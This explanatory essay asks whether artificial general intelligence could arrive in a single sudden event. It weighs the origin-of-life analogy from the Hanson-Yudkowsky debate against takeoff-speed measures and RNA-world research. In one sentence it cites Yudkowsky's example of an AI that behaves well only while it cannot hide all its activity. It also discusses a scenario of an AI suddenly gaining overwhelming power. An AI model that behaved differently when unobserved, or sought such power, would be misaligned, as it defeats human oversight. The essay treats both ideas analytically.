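# Could artificial general intelligence arrive in a single sudden event? The origin-of-life analogy and the evidence

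## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing software. For most of the field's history, the successful systems were narrow, meaning that each performed well only on the kind of task it was built or trained for. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best Go players but could not play draughts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at about the level of a skilled human. Definitions differ, though, and some of the disagreement about how AGI will arrive is disagreement about what the term means.

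Some people expect AGI to arrive as a single event. They think narrow progress will accumulate for a long time, and then AI will become general in one short transition that could not be predicted from earlier trends. A common comparison is with the origin of life, which supposedly happened when one molecule began to copy itself. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued along these lines. If the claim is right, nobody will get a useful warning and any preparation has to happen beforehand, but if it is wrong, people can track AI's progress and respond as it happens.

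Nobody can check the claim in this form. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of his company's new model GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. An event comparable to the origin of life ought to leave less room for argument about whether it has happened. The two men may, however, have meant something milder. AGI used to be a term in technical papers, but its meaning has since shifted, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

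### What people have meant by "singularity"

People most often call the supposed event a "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. In technology, it means a moment after which change is too fast or too strange to foresee, but the writers who gave it that meaning had different moments in mind.

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word "singularity" to technological progress. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled the conversation in the 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark did not mention thinking machines.

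In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

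*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) set the popular meaning of the term. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, defined the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He reasoned that once minds better than ours drive progress, it speeds up, including progress in making better minds. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the trigger to surprise the researchers themselves, and pictured them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

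In both Good and Vinge, the intelligence explosion starts from a machine that is already better than people, so it comes after human-level AI. The claim at issue here is that AGI itself arrives in a sudden event. Many arguments miss this difference and wrongly quote Good in support of a sudden arrival. AI could take decades to reach human level and then improve explosively, or it could reach human level overnight and then improve slowly. The passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI is called takeoff, and its speed is measured by how long it takes. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, traces that definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff is some reason to expect large effects soon after AGI, but no reason to expect AGI itself to arrive suddenly.

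Later usage is looser still. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, distinguishes a strict mathematical sense of "singularity" from a casual one. In the strict sense, only hyperbolic growth qualifies, because its growth rate rises with size and it therefore reaches infinity at a finite date. In the casual sense, people say "the Singularity" for any rapid takeoff, including exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) found that careful accounts share three ingredients: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. By discontinuity he means a turning point in history, an image taken from black holes, and he allows it to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. A turning point that lasts several decades is not a single event in any sense worth testing. Eden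 also mentions the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts superintelligence and acceleration but rejects discontinuity, which suggests that the three ideas can be separated.

### Four statements in one

The single-event claim contains at least four statements, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Capability jumps. Around the arrival of AGI, what the best systems can do rises far above the line that earlier progress had followed.
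2. The jump happens in one place. One system, or one developer, makes it while everybody else stays well behind.
3. Nobody could have predicted the jump, even roughly, by extending earlier trends.
4. Large effects on the world follow quickly, within months or at most a few years.

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, and its size is usually measured in years of progress at the old rate. Such a jump can be predictable. Suppose that ability stays flat while developers add computing power, then leaps once the power passes a certain level. A chart of test scores by year would show a discontinuity, but someone who knew that level and tracked computing power could have predicted the year of the jump. Vinge's forecast is partly like this, because he based his range of dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware but expected the event itself to come as a shock.

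Experts can be surprised even without a sudden jump in performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told the Poggio Lab at MIT that in 2015 his team was working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, and that he knew of nobody then who thought such prediction would lead to general intelligence. He now thinks it did, mostly through scale. That surprise was about which method would work, and it does not show that performance jumped on any particular day. Expert surprise is also weaker evidence of a jump than performance departing from its earlier trend, because the experts may not have plotted that trend.

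Whether the change happens in one place is a separate question. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may come through societies of AI agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model. Vinge's waking network is an older version of the idea. Such an arrival could still be sudden, but it would have no single location, so the comparison with one molecule in one pond would be much weaker. The relevant measurement is the gap, in months, between the leading developer and the next few.

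As for quick effects, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on thresholds in how well agents coordinate, which tests of one AI working alone miss. A leap in individual skill could therefore leave the economy much as it was, while a modest gain could change it a great deal if it carried agents over a coordination threshold.

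Splitting the claim also lowers the probability a person can sensibly give it, though people who find each part plausible often talk as if the whole were plausible too. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks a capability jump is 40% likely. If a jump happens, she thinks it is 50% likely to happen in one place. If both hold, she thinks the jump is 70% likely to be unpredictable, and if all three hold, 60% likely to have quick effects. She should then give the full claim a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 8%.

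Two other developments can be mistaken for a jump. One is fast but continuous acceleration, in which each year's gain is larger than the last. Plotted over a long enough period, such a curve looks vertical. Testing the systems monthly instead of yearly would reveal the difference, because continuous acceleration would show up as many small steps, while a true jump would stay the same size. The other is a change of mechanism whose effects come slowly. Researchers find a new way of building AI and its behaviour changes in kind, but the rest of the world takes decades to feel the effects. A historian might well call that change the decisive event, even though people living through it would have had plenty of time to react.

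### Three ways to measure suddenness

The most direct way to measure a discontinuity is to fit a trend to past progress in an ability, then count how many years of progress at that rate a new system delivers at once. Suppose the best score on a reasoning test has risen by 4 points a year for a decade, from 20 to 60, and a year later a new system scores 84. The trend predicted 64, so the system is 20 points above it, a discontinuity of five years. Where growth is exponential, the count is based on doublings. A 32-fold gain is five doublings, which is five years' progress for a quantity that doubles every year and fifty for one that doubles every ten, so the size of an improvement means little without the old rate.

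This measure needs only a record and a new data point, works equally well for ships, explosives and software, and bears directly on whether capability jumps. Its weakness is that researchers can choose which record to use. If they run a test only every five years, steady progress will look like a series of jumps. A change in testing conditions can also look like a change in ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone using the measure should choose the test, the trend line and the number of years that will count as a jump before looking at the new result.

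In a 2018 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved the question from test scores to the economy. His test is whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The four years must end before the single year begins because, unless output has just collapsed, any year in which it doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which it also doubled. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. At 3% a year, doubling takes over 23 years. Even the gradual outcome in Christiano's test would therefore be an unprecedented boom, which makes its usual label, "slow takeoff", misleading.

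World output covers every industry and is hard to skew by picking a favourable benchmark. But the test measures AI's effects rather than its ability. Yudkowsky objected that output may stay on trend until everything changes. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little to output when approval and distribution take most of the time. If he is right, growth could look ordinary for a while after a large jump in capability. The test also gives its result late, and it gives no result if output never doubles in a year.

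Cotra's proposal lies between the two. She takes the average pace of discovery and improvement over the past twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that at some date, say 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields will then make in each calendar year.

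People's answers differ enormously. On the classic fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards it takes only months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback needs automated factories and chip plants as well as automated researchers. It builds up over years, and physical signs of it appear before the fully automated scientist does. On a third view there is no takeoff, because AI makes research only modestly faster or just stops it from slowing down, and the figure stays near one.

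With this measure, the parties don't have to agree on what "superintelligence" means, and it tracks what most of them are worried about. In Cotra's example, whether a country with a six-month lead in AI could use it to decide a war depends on whether six months brings a few improvements or centuries' worth of progress in weapons technology. However, somebody has to judge what counts as a year of progress in materials science, and reasonable judges will differ. The measure would also register even the most dramatic jump some months late, because even on the fast view, as Cotra describes it, physical technology hardly advances while software is improving explosively.

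Counting years of progress is therefore the right way to measure capability, and a separate count for each developer also helps show whether the jump happened in one place. Output and physical technology are ways to measure effects. None of the three can settle whether anyone could have seen the change coming, which requires dated forecasts written beforehand.

### How a definition can create or remove a jump

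All of this assumes that people know AGI when they see it. Suppose that intellectual work consists of ten abilities, each scored so that 100 is the level of a skilled human. Today the scores run from 50 to 95 in steps of 5, and each rises by exactly 5 points a year. If AGI means an average score of 100, it arrives in five and a half years. If it means human level in eight of the ten abilities, it takes eight years, and if it means human level in all ten, it takes ten. Under each definition, AGI arrives on a particular day, and a newspaper could report an event. That event exists only because the definition sets a threshold, since the abilities themselves improve steadily throughout.

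A definition can also hide a real jump. If the weakest ability leaps from 50 to 90 overnight, it makes eight years of progress at once. But the average rises by only 4 points, which is less than ten months' worth of progress, and most people charting the average would mistake the jump for a quarter of good progress.

According to the AGI Society, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. This threshold works very well for settling a bet but poorly for detecting a sudden jump in ability, because the step from seven tasks to eight may be no larger than the step from six to seven.

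One response is to give up the line altogether. Tim Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay of November 2026, starts from a continuum of general intelligence, and the longer report that he wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind supplies the formal backing. It borrows a score that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised in 2007, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose:

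$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the agent's expected performance on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit of description halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count the most. The scale doesn't define where generality begins, so people have to choose a threshold for "AGI". Genewein and colleagues set theirs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

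A continuous scale of generality is weaker evidence against a single event than it may appear. It removes one reason to expect a jump, the idea that a system either has generality or lacks it. But movement along a continuous scale can still be sudden, as when the temperature rises in a gas explosion. Genewein and colleagues also grant that the score rises smoothly with computing power only for ideal algorithms, and that actual systems and actual progress may be uneven. They conclude cautiously that the picture of a single step change "could be inaccurate" and that a series of transformative changes may fit better. They allow that AI progress may keep accelerating, so they doubt that the change would be a single event, not that it would be fast.

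Agüera y Arcas goes further, arguing that the models are already general, though "jagged", meaning very good at some things and strangely bad at others. He says he changed his mind in 2021 because of LaMDA, a conversational model inside Google. LaMDA was weak by later standards, but it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, comment on a poem, explain why a joke was funny and apply a concept he had just made up. He then expected further progress to come from more scale and some tweaking, without a profound qualitative jump.

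If Agüera y Arcas is right, AGI has already arrived and the world did not change within the year, which would refute the claim that large effects follow quickly. But his argument depends heavily on his definition. If a system counts as general once it can do a wide range of things in minimal form, all later progress is a matter of degree by definition. He says himself that most specialists disagree with him, and that long-term memory remains unsolved. A taxonomy from Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google shows how widely the meaning of AGI can vary. As *AGI Defined*, a news summary, reports, it classed the large multimodal models of its day as "emerging AGI", while the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues corresponds to another of its levels, "competent AGI". Cotra notes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean a milder kind, which automatically lengthens the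 takeoff they expect afterwards. Someone who says that AGI came and little happened may therefore be right about the mild kind without having shown anything about the stronger kind.

One argument for keeping a threshold is that many jobs require several abilities at once. In the imaginary world of ten abilities, employers can't hand over a job that needs all ten completely until year ten. By then the strongest ability stands at 145, so the first system that qualifies is far better than a person at most of the job. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of real AGI. Because current models are already superhuman in many respects, they expect the first system that meets their definition to be superhuman at many tasks when it qualifies. Smooth progress in abilities can therefore have abrupt effects. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave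 well, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything, which may take only a small gain in skill.

There are real thresholds at which AI gains the last ability it needs for a job, but there are many of them. A radiologist's job needs different abilities from a plumber's, and AI need not acquire both sets in the same month. For AGI to arrive as one event, either a single missing ability must be keeping AI from most kinds of work, or crossing one threshold must quickly lead to crossing the rest. The obvious candidate for such a threshold is the point at which AI can do AI research without people. Both routes are possible, and both are more definite than "AI becomes general". Somebody could look for a missing ability that most kinds of work require, or for a laboratory whose human researchers no longer affect its pace.

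## Setting out the argument from the origin of life

Yudkowsky compared AI with the origin of life in 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog where both of them wrote. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself, within weeks or even hours, until it is far smarter than anything else around. The comparison starts in his post *The First World Takeover*, which is about the first replicator. A replicator is anything that causes more copies of itself to exist, with occasional errors that later copies inherit. AI does not come up in that post, so a reader has to piece the full argument together from several:

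1. Before life, a pattern was common only if it formed easily by chance or lasted a long time.
2. The first replicator began a cumulative search, in which each success became the starting point for the next try.
3. The search made the difference, and the amount of matter taking part in it hardly counted.
4. Nobody could have seen this coming by extending earlier trends, because nothing before it had searched.
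5. An AI that improves its own design would also be a new kind of search.
6. AI could therefore break with earlier trends as sharply as life did, and from as small a beginning.

### Why copying errors matter more than copies

In Yudkowsky's account, not much happened in the first nine billion years of the universe. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass their longevity on to later stars. A one-in-a-trillion pattern can arise by chance in about a trillion tries. Such a pattern has 40 "bits" of improbability, because 2 to the 40th power is roughly a trillion. Nobody should expect to find a 1,000-bit pattern anywhere in a universe that runs on chance. Yudkowsky grants that this universe was not purely random, since stars made planets more likely and planets made pools of chemicals more likely, but no process in that chain produced and tested variations on earlier successes.

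The first replicator may have been a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, or a ring of chemicals that each helped the next to form. Yudkowsky gives it a made-up probability. Suppose that somebody samples things at random from every planet with tidal pools, and that each has a chance of 10⁻³⁰ of being this pattern by accident. If the replicator then makes ten billion copies of itself, the chance of coming across the pattern rises to

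$$10^{-30}\times 10^{10}=10^{-20}$$

That huge gain is only in how common one existing pattern is. Copying has removed about 33 of the original 100 bits, but it has produced no new patterns, and it stops once the pool is full.

Copying errors make invention possible. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a much better replicator differs from the first by five changes, and that each change appears in one copy in a million. The chance of all five appearing in the same copy is 10⁻³⁰, so even ten billion copies would almost certainly not include one. But if each change helps on its own, the changes can accumulate one at a time. Among ten billion copies, about 10,000 have the first change. They multiply faster than the rest, and once there are ten billion of them, about 10,000 of those have the second change as well. After five such rounds, the better replicator is common. This process fails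 if any of the five changes is useless until the others are in place, because natural selection favors a change only for its immediate benefit.

Yudkowsky uses two thought experiments to argue that the amount of living matter is only a measure of evolution's progress. In one, a small device tests how well each pattern would copy itself and records the results as numbers. It would find the same patterns as evolution while using almost no matter. In the other, somebody replaces several tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The world then contains less living matter, but the history of life has jumped forward by billions of years. If he is right, an AI project's small size relative to the world economy is no reason to think that it could not come to dominate that economy.

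He doesn't claim that he would have predicted any of this. He thinks an observer who knew only stars and rocks might have seen the first replicator and expected it to fill its tidal pool and stop, though a sufficiently clever observer could have worked out the consequences from the behaviour of atoms. He therefore claims only that extending trends would have failed. Hanson accepted the whole story, except that he thought life had probably begun before the Earth existed.

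### The step from life to AI

The argument then depends on whether self-improving AI would be as new as the first replicator was. Yudkowsky argues that it would be in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier post reprinted in the debate book. He defines an optimisation process as anything that reliably finds designs that would be very rare by chance, which includes both evolution and human thought. He separates the process that does the searching from the designs it finds. Evolution produced cats, for example, but cats don't improve the way evolution searches. There have been a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution works by combining genes from different parents. Likewise, people have discovered calculus and learned to make steel, but they still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own design would be improving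 the search process itself, which Yudkowsky calls a break with "the entire past since the first replicator".

*Surprised by Brains* uses the first replicator as a precedent. In it, two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about the first humans. The sceptic knows that evolution takes millions of years to build anything complicated, and guesses that brains might at best be 50% faster. The believer says a thousand times faster, and points out that the first replicator would have sounded just as absurd beforehand. Even the believer's boldest prediction, that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years, turns out to be far too timid. The dialogue is a good warning against dismissing a forecast because it sounds ridiculous, but most such forecasts are false, and the dialogue doesn't help identify the true ones.

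Yudkowsky also gives a counterexample, EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. The program worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It won a space-war game championship without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considers it more fully self-modifying than people or evolution, so by the reasoning above it was a new kind of search. Yet after a while its improvements stopped leading to further improvements. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge of the world, and spent the following years entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and noted that it would make a sudden takeoff through clever redesign less likely.

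Whichever explanation is right, a new kind of search is not enough to cause a sudden change. The first replicator could be extremely bad at searching and still have an enormous effect, because nothing else was searching. A self-improving AI would start in a world where many engineers are already improving AI, and it would add little to their work until it could do that work about as well as they do. How good it must be before its improvements become self-sustaining has to be calculated, and the origin-of-life analogy doesn't help with that calculation.

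The comparison also fits the single-event claim less well than people assume. The claim involves a long build-up of narrow progress, but in Yudkowsky's account nothing built up before life, which is why he thinks life was such a break. AI research, by contrast, has been a cumulative search by people from the start. The speed doesn't match either. By the dates Hanson quotes in the debate, more than three billion years separate the first cells from the first many-celled animals, so the origin of life looks like a change of mechanism whose effects came slowly. Yudkowsky expects AI to be quick for other reasons, mainly that computers run much faster than neurons and that intelligent search wastes far fewer tries than evolution. Those reasons may be good, but they don't depend on the comparison with the origin of life.

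### Hanson's replies

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be enormous. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Yudkowsky had contrasted "surface analogies", which he distrusted, with reasoning about causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson rejected this contrast because every comparison ignores some details and keeps others, and what matters is whether it keeps the right ones for its purpose. His example is a hammer, whose weight and volume determine whether it will be a nuisance to carry, while its colour and texture determine whether it would look good on a wall, a purpose for which comparing it with a mask is sensible.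 Hanson thought that studies of innovation and economic growth keep the right details for thinking about AI, and that in those respects AI resembles earlier speed-ups such as farming and industry.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answered the next day by asking where such groupings come from. People can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because others who drank it died. They can also predict it from his body chemistry and what hemlock does to nerves and muscles, even if nobody has drunk it before. Yudkowsky argued that only the second method works for something new, and that anyone who groups brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together has already assumed most of what he wants to prove. Hanson replied that his grouping was not arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the ideas behind it, while Yudkowsky's ideas were his own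 and almost untested. Hanson has continued to make this complaint, and in *Vet Abstractions* he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

Testing is a good reason to trust an idea in the area where people tested it. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky read Hanson's paper on growth with machine intelligence and found that it treated AI as ever cheaper labour and did not include minds that think faster than people do. Hanson answered that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity. But nine women cannot have a baby in one month, as Yudkowsky put it, and having a hundred times as many researchers is not the same as having researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky was right on this point, because the standard tools left out what the two were arguing about.

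Yudkowsky's own ideas did poorly when Hanson tried to test them. Hanson reasoned that if changes to the search process matter most, the biggest speed-ups in history should coincide with them. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, he judged that perhaps two involved such a change. Yudkowsky objected that fossils are a bad measure of how fast evolution searches. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, and there would then be fewer wolves, although evolution had found a better design. The objection is fair, but it also means that he cannot use fossils to support his theory. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his theory to.

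Hanson's more damaging reply was about causes, as Yudkowsky's own argument was. He agreed that life had won completely, leaving no trace of any rival form, but he thought this was mainly because its improvements could not spread to anything outside it. A rock cannot learn to replicate by watching a replicator, and chimpanzees could not acquire the genes that gave humans better brains. Farmers and factory owners had far smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Yudkowsky answered that people could not copy an AI's improvements either, since nobody can install a better thinking algorithm in a human brain. Hanson then asked why other AIs could not copy them.

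Yudkowsky answered that AI programs shared very little with one another. That was true in 2008, when projects used very different designs, but it is much less true of today's leading systems. Most of these are large neural networks trained in similar ways, so a method that improves one is likely to improve the rest. Secrecy can delay the spread, but a delay of a few months is a much weaker barrier than the one between living things and rocks. The origin of life is therefore poor evidence that a jump in AI would happen in one place.

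Yudkowsky claimed less for the comparison than many people who repeat it. He told Hanson that the dawn of life was the only event he would compare with self-improving AI, but that he meant the comparison only as an answer to the question "How large an event?" He did not think anyone could extrapolate from one to the other.

### Does it matter that people expect AGI?

A reader named Tyrrell raised a different objection in the comments under *The First World Takeover*. He accepted that life began abruptly and that nearly all the matter in the universe had no influence on how it went. But he argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion, that present knowledge is useless for predicting the next such event, follows only if present knowledge doesn't include the idea of that event. Nothing in the lifeless universe would have led an observer to imagine life, but people have been predicting human-level AI for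 decades. Hanson even had a particular route in mind, emulating human brains on computers. If the first replicator matters as an example of something nobody could have imagined, it is a bad model for human-level AI.

People can expect AGI without knowing when it will come or how abruptly. They expect it largely because they know that brains are intelligent and see no reason why machines could not be. That reasoning gives no date, and it is equally compatible with a sudden jump and a gradual climb.

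A story Yudkowsky tells elsewhere in the debate shows that an event can be both expected and abrupt. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that a chain reaction could sustain itself once the 57th layer was in place. During the final experiment, the team drew a control rod out a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. After the last adjustment it kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Someone who judged only by the small effect of each earlier layer would not have expected the 57th to be any different.

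Tyrrell's objection does not rule out a jump. But answering it with Fermi's reactor means giving up the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump, which was the main thing the first replicator seemed to illustrate. Fermi knew what to measure and roughly where the threshold lay. Yudkowsky could reply that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and he admits that his own supports only loose predictions, such as that progress should speed up at some point. He may well be right, but the surprise would then come from gaps in what people know about AI, and we would have to study AI to find out how large those gaps are.

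### Synthetic life and the missing complexity

An essayist who distrusts confident forecasts of AGI makes a different comparison with life, likening building AGI to building a bacterium from scratch. The bacterium would have to grow, divide, repair itself, avoid poisons and evolve, and its makers could not copy a natural one. Nobody knows how much they would have to invent. Evolution put an enormous number of working ideas into bacteria. Some are surely unnecessary, but nobody can say which, and being able to read a genome doesn't mean being able to design one.

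This makes progress hard to judge. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a cell whose entire genome was chemically synthesized, and in 2016 it produced a version with the smallest genome of any self-replicating organism. The cells were alive, but their makers had copied most of the design, so their success revealed little about how close anyone was to designing life. The essayist suspects that the same is true of language models, which can write programs but learned how from an immense amount of human work. He also imagines an oily molecule that forms bubbles that grow and split. On video the bubbles would look strikingly lifelike, but nobody could say whether they were 1% or 30% of the way to a living cell.

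The comparison gives good reason to doubt any chart that treats rising test scores as a known fraction of the distance to AGI. But it becomes weaker as AI produces more results that nobody had reached before, because AI then looks less like a copied genome. The essayist himself says the parallel is far from perfect, partly because biologists understand genomes better than anyone understands minds.

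It is less clear whether missing complexity implies a sudden arrival. Hanson also thought that minds consist of a vast number of interdependent details, and he concluded that they improve gradually, as cities do. That follows if each new detail makes the system a little better. But if a system needs nearly all the details before it works at all, decades of steady invention could end in abrupt success. Someone who believes that a lot of complexity is still missing should expect AGI's arrival to be hard to date, but can consistently expect it to come either suddenly or gradually.

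### Which parts of the comparison hold

Replication mattered at the origin of life because imperfect copying was the only way to search for better variants. Software is easy to copy, which can make an AI system look like a replicator, but the copies are normally exact and developers have other ways to search.

| | At the origin of life | In AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | A pattern that caused copies of itself to form | A trained model, or in future an AI that designs its successor | Partly. People still decide which models to copy and build. An AI that designed its successors would come closer, though a successor is a new design and no copy. |
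| Copying | Used up raw material and filled the pool | Takes little time once the hardware exists | Yes, and it is far easier for AI. It spreads an ability without improving it. |
| Error | Random, and the only source of new designs | Deliberate changes by researchers, and training | No. AI does not depend on copying accidents, which is a reason to expect faster progress than evolution made. |
| Environment | No rivals, and nothing that could imitate the replicator | Other developers and other AI systems, which can imitate improvements | No. This is Hanson's argument against a jump in one place. |
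| Search | The first cumulative search of any kind | Joins a search that people have been carrying out for decades | Only if AI comes to improve the search process itself, and does it well enough for the gains to continue. |

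## Checking whether life began in one sudden event

The comparison between AGI and the origin of life works only if life began abruptly, and nobody knows whether it did. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) notes that scientists still have no satisfying mechanism by which disordered chemistry could have produced a first simple cell. Quanta Magazine's *The Evolving Story of How Chemistry Became Biology* (2026) describes researchers who argued for decades over which molecules came first and are now rethinking what life is. Most of the competing accounts include both a gradual build-up and a sharp threshold, while others include only one. Whether life then changed the planet quickly is a separate question, for which the evidence is much better.

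### RNA first

The picture of one self-copying molecule comes mostly from the RNA-first account, which the biochemist Walter Gilbert named the "RNA world" in 1986. In living cells, DNA stores genetic information and proteins do most of the chemical work. Cells need proteins to copy DNA and need DNA to make proteins, so it is hard to see how either could have come first. RNA can do both jobs, though less well. It is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter, so it carries information, and some chains fold into shapes that speed up reactions. Biologists call such a chain a ribozyme. The part of a modern cell that links amino acids into proteins is a ribozyme, which looks like a leftover from a time before proteins. The account has five steps:

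1. Chemistry on the young Earth produces the letters of RNA.
2. The letters join into short random chains, perhaps on mineral surfaces or in freezing water.
3. One chain happens to fold into a ribozyme that copies RNA, including chains like itself.
4. Copies with useful errors multiply faster than the rest, and evolution begins.
5. RNA comes to direct the making of proteins, which take over most of the chemical work, while DNA takes over storage.

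Only the third step looks like a single event, and how sudden it was depends on how good the first copying ribozyme had to be. In the laboratory, copying ability comes in degrees. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, a review, traces the progress, much of which came from evolving ribozymes in test tubes. In 2001 the best ribozyme could lengthen a strand by up to 14 letters. By 2013 one could build strands of more than 200 letters, longer than itself, but only from favourable templates, and it could not copy its own sequence. Later ribozymes repeatedly copied another small ribozyme accurately enough to keep it working.

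Those ribozymes were too long to be likely to form by chance. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible chains of 200 letters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In February 2026, *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) reported a copying ribozyme of only 45 letters, called QT45. There are about 10²⁷ chains of that length, and one of each would weigh some 30 tonnes, which is very little for a planet. According to UKRI's *Scientists’ chemical breakthrough sheds light on origins of life*, the team made vast pools of random RNA, picked out chains with some copying activity and improved them over repeated rounds, so it did not need to search every possible chain. *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life*, published by the team's laboratory, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, concludes that copying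 ribozymes are probably much simpler and more common than people had thought.

QT45 still does not replicate by itself. In partly frozen, slightly alkaline water, and supplied with ready-made groups of three letters, it built its complementary strand, whose letters pair with its own. It also built a copy of itself, using that strand as a template. These were separate reactions, as ScienceAlert points out, and for the second one the experimenters supplied only the groups it needed. Each yielded about 0.2% in 72 days. At that rate, a template would take roughly a century to yield one copy, and it would have to survive that long. The best small copier so far is therefore well short of sustaining itself, though it can already carry out part of the process.

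Even full self-copying might not have been the decisive step. Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026) raises the possibility that life needed more than molecules that could copy themselves, mutate and evolve.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be before evolution can hold on to what it finds. Suppose that a molecule has L letters and that each copying step gets each letter right with probability q. A copy is then perfect with probability q to the power L. Suppose also that the molecule multiplies σ times as fast as its faulty copies. It can hold its own only if

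$$\sigma q^{L}>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L<\frac{\ln\sigma}{-\ln q}$$

Above that length, copying errors build up faster than selection removes them. The sequence is lost among random variants, even though it copies itself better than any of them.

*Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review, links QT45's accuracy to this limit. QT45 got 94.1% of the letters right when it built its complementary strand. At that rate, a 45-letter copy is perfect about one time in 15, so QT45 would have to multiply more than 15 times as fast as its faulty copies. With a tenfold advantage, the longest chain it could maintain would have about 38 letters, seven too few. If its accuracy rose to just over 95%, the same advantage would be enough to maintain all 45. The true limit is probably looser, because the formula assumes that every letter matters, while some can change without doing harm.

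The threshold is sharp for any one molecule, since a gain of one percentage point in copying accuracy separates a sequence that lasts from one that is lost to errors. But crossing it allows only slightly longer sequences. With the same tenfold advantage, 99% accuracy allows about 230 letters and 99.9% allows about 2,300, so a line of molecules could gradually grow longer as its copying became more accurate. Eigen's formula is therefore at least as consistent with a gradual origin of life as with a sudden one.

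### Hypercycles

It is hard to explain how replicators first grew longer, because accurate copying seems to need long molecules, which themselves need accurate copying. In the late 1970s Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a solution called the hypercycle, a ring of short replicators in which each helps the next to copy itself and the last helps the first. Each replicator stays below the length limit, but the ring as a whole holds more information than any one of them could.

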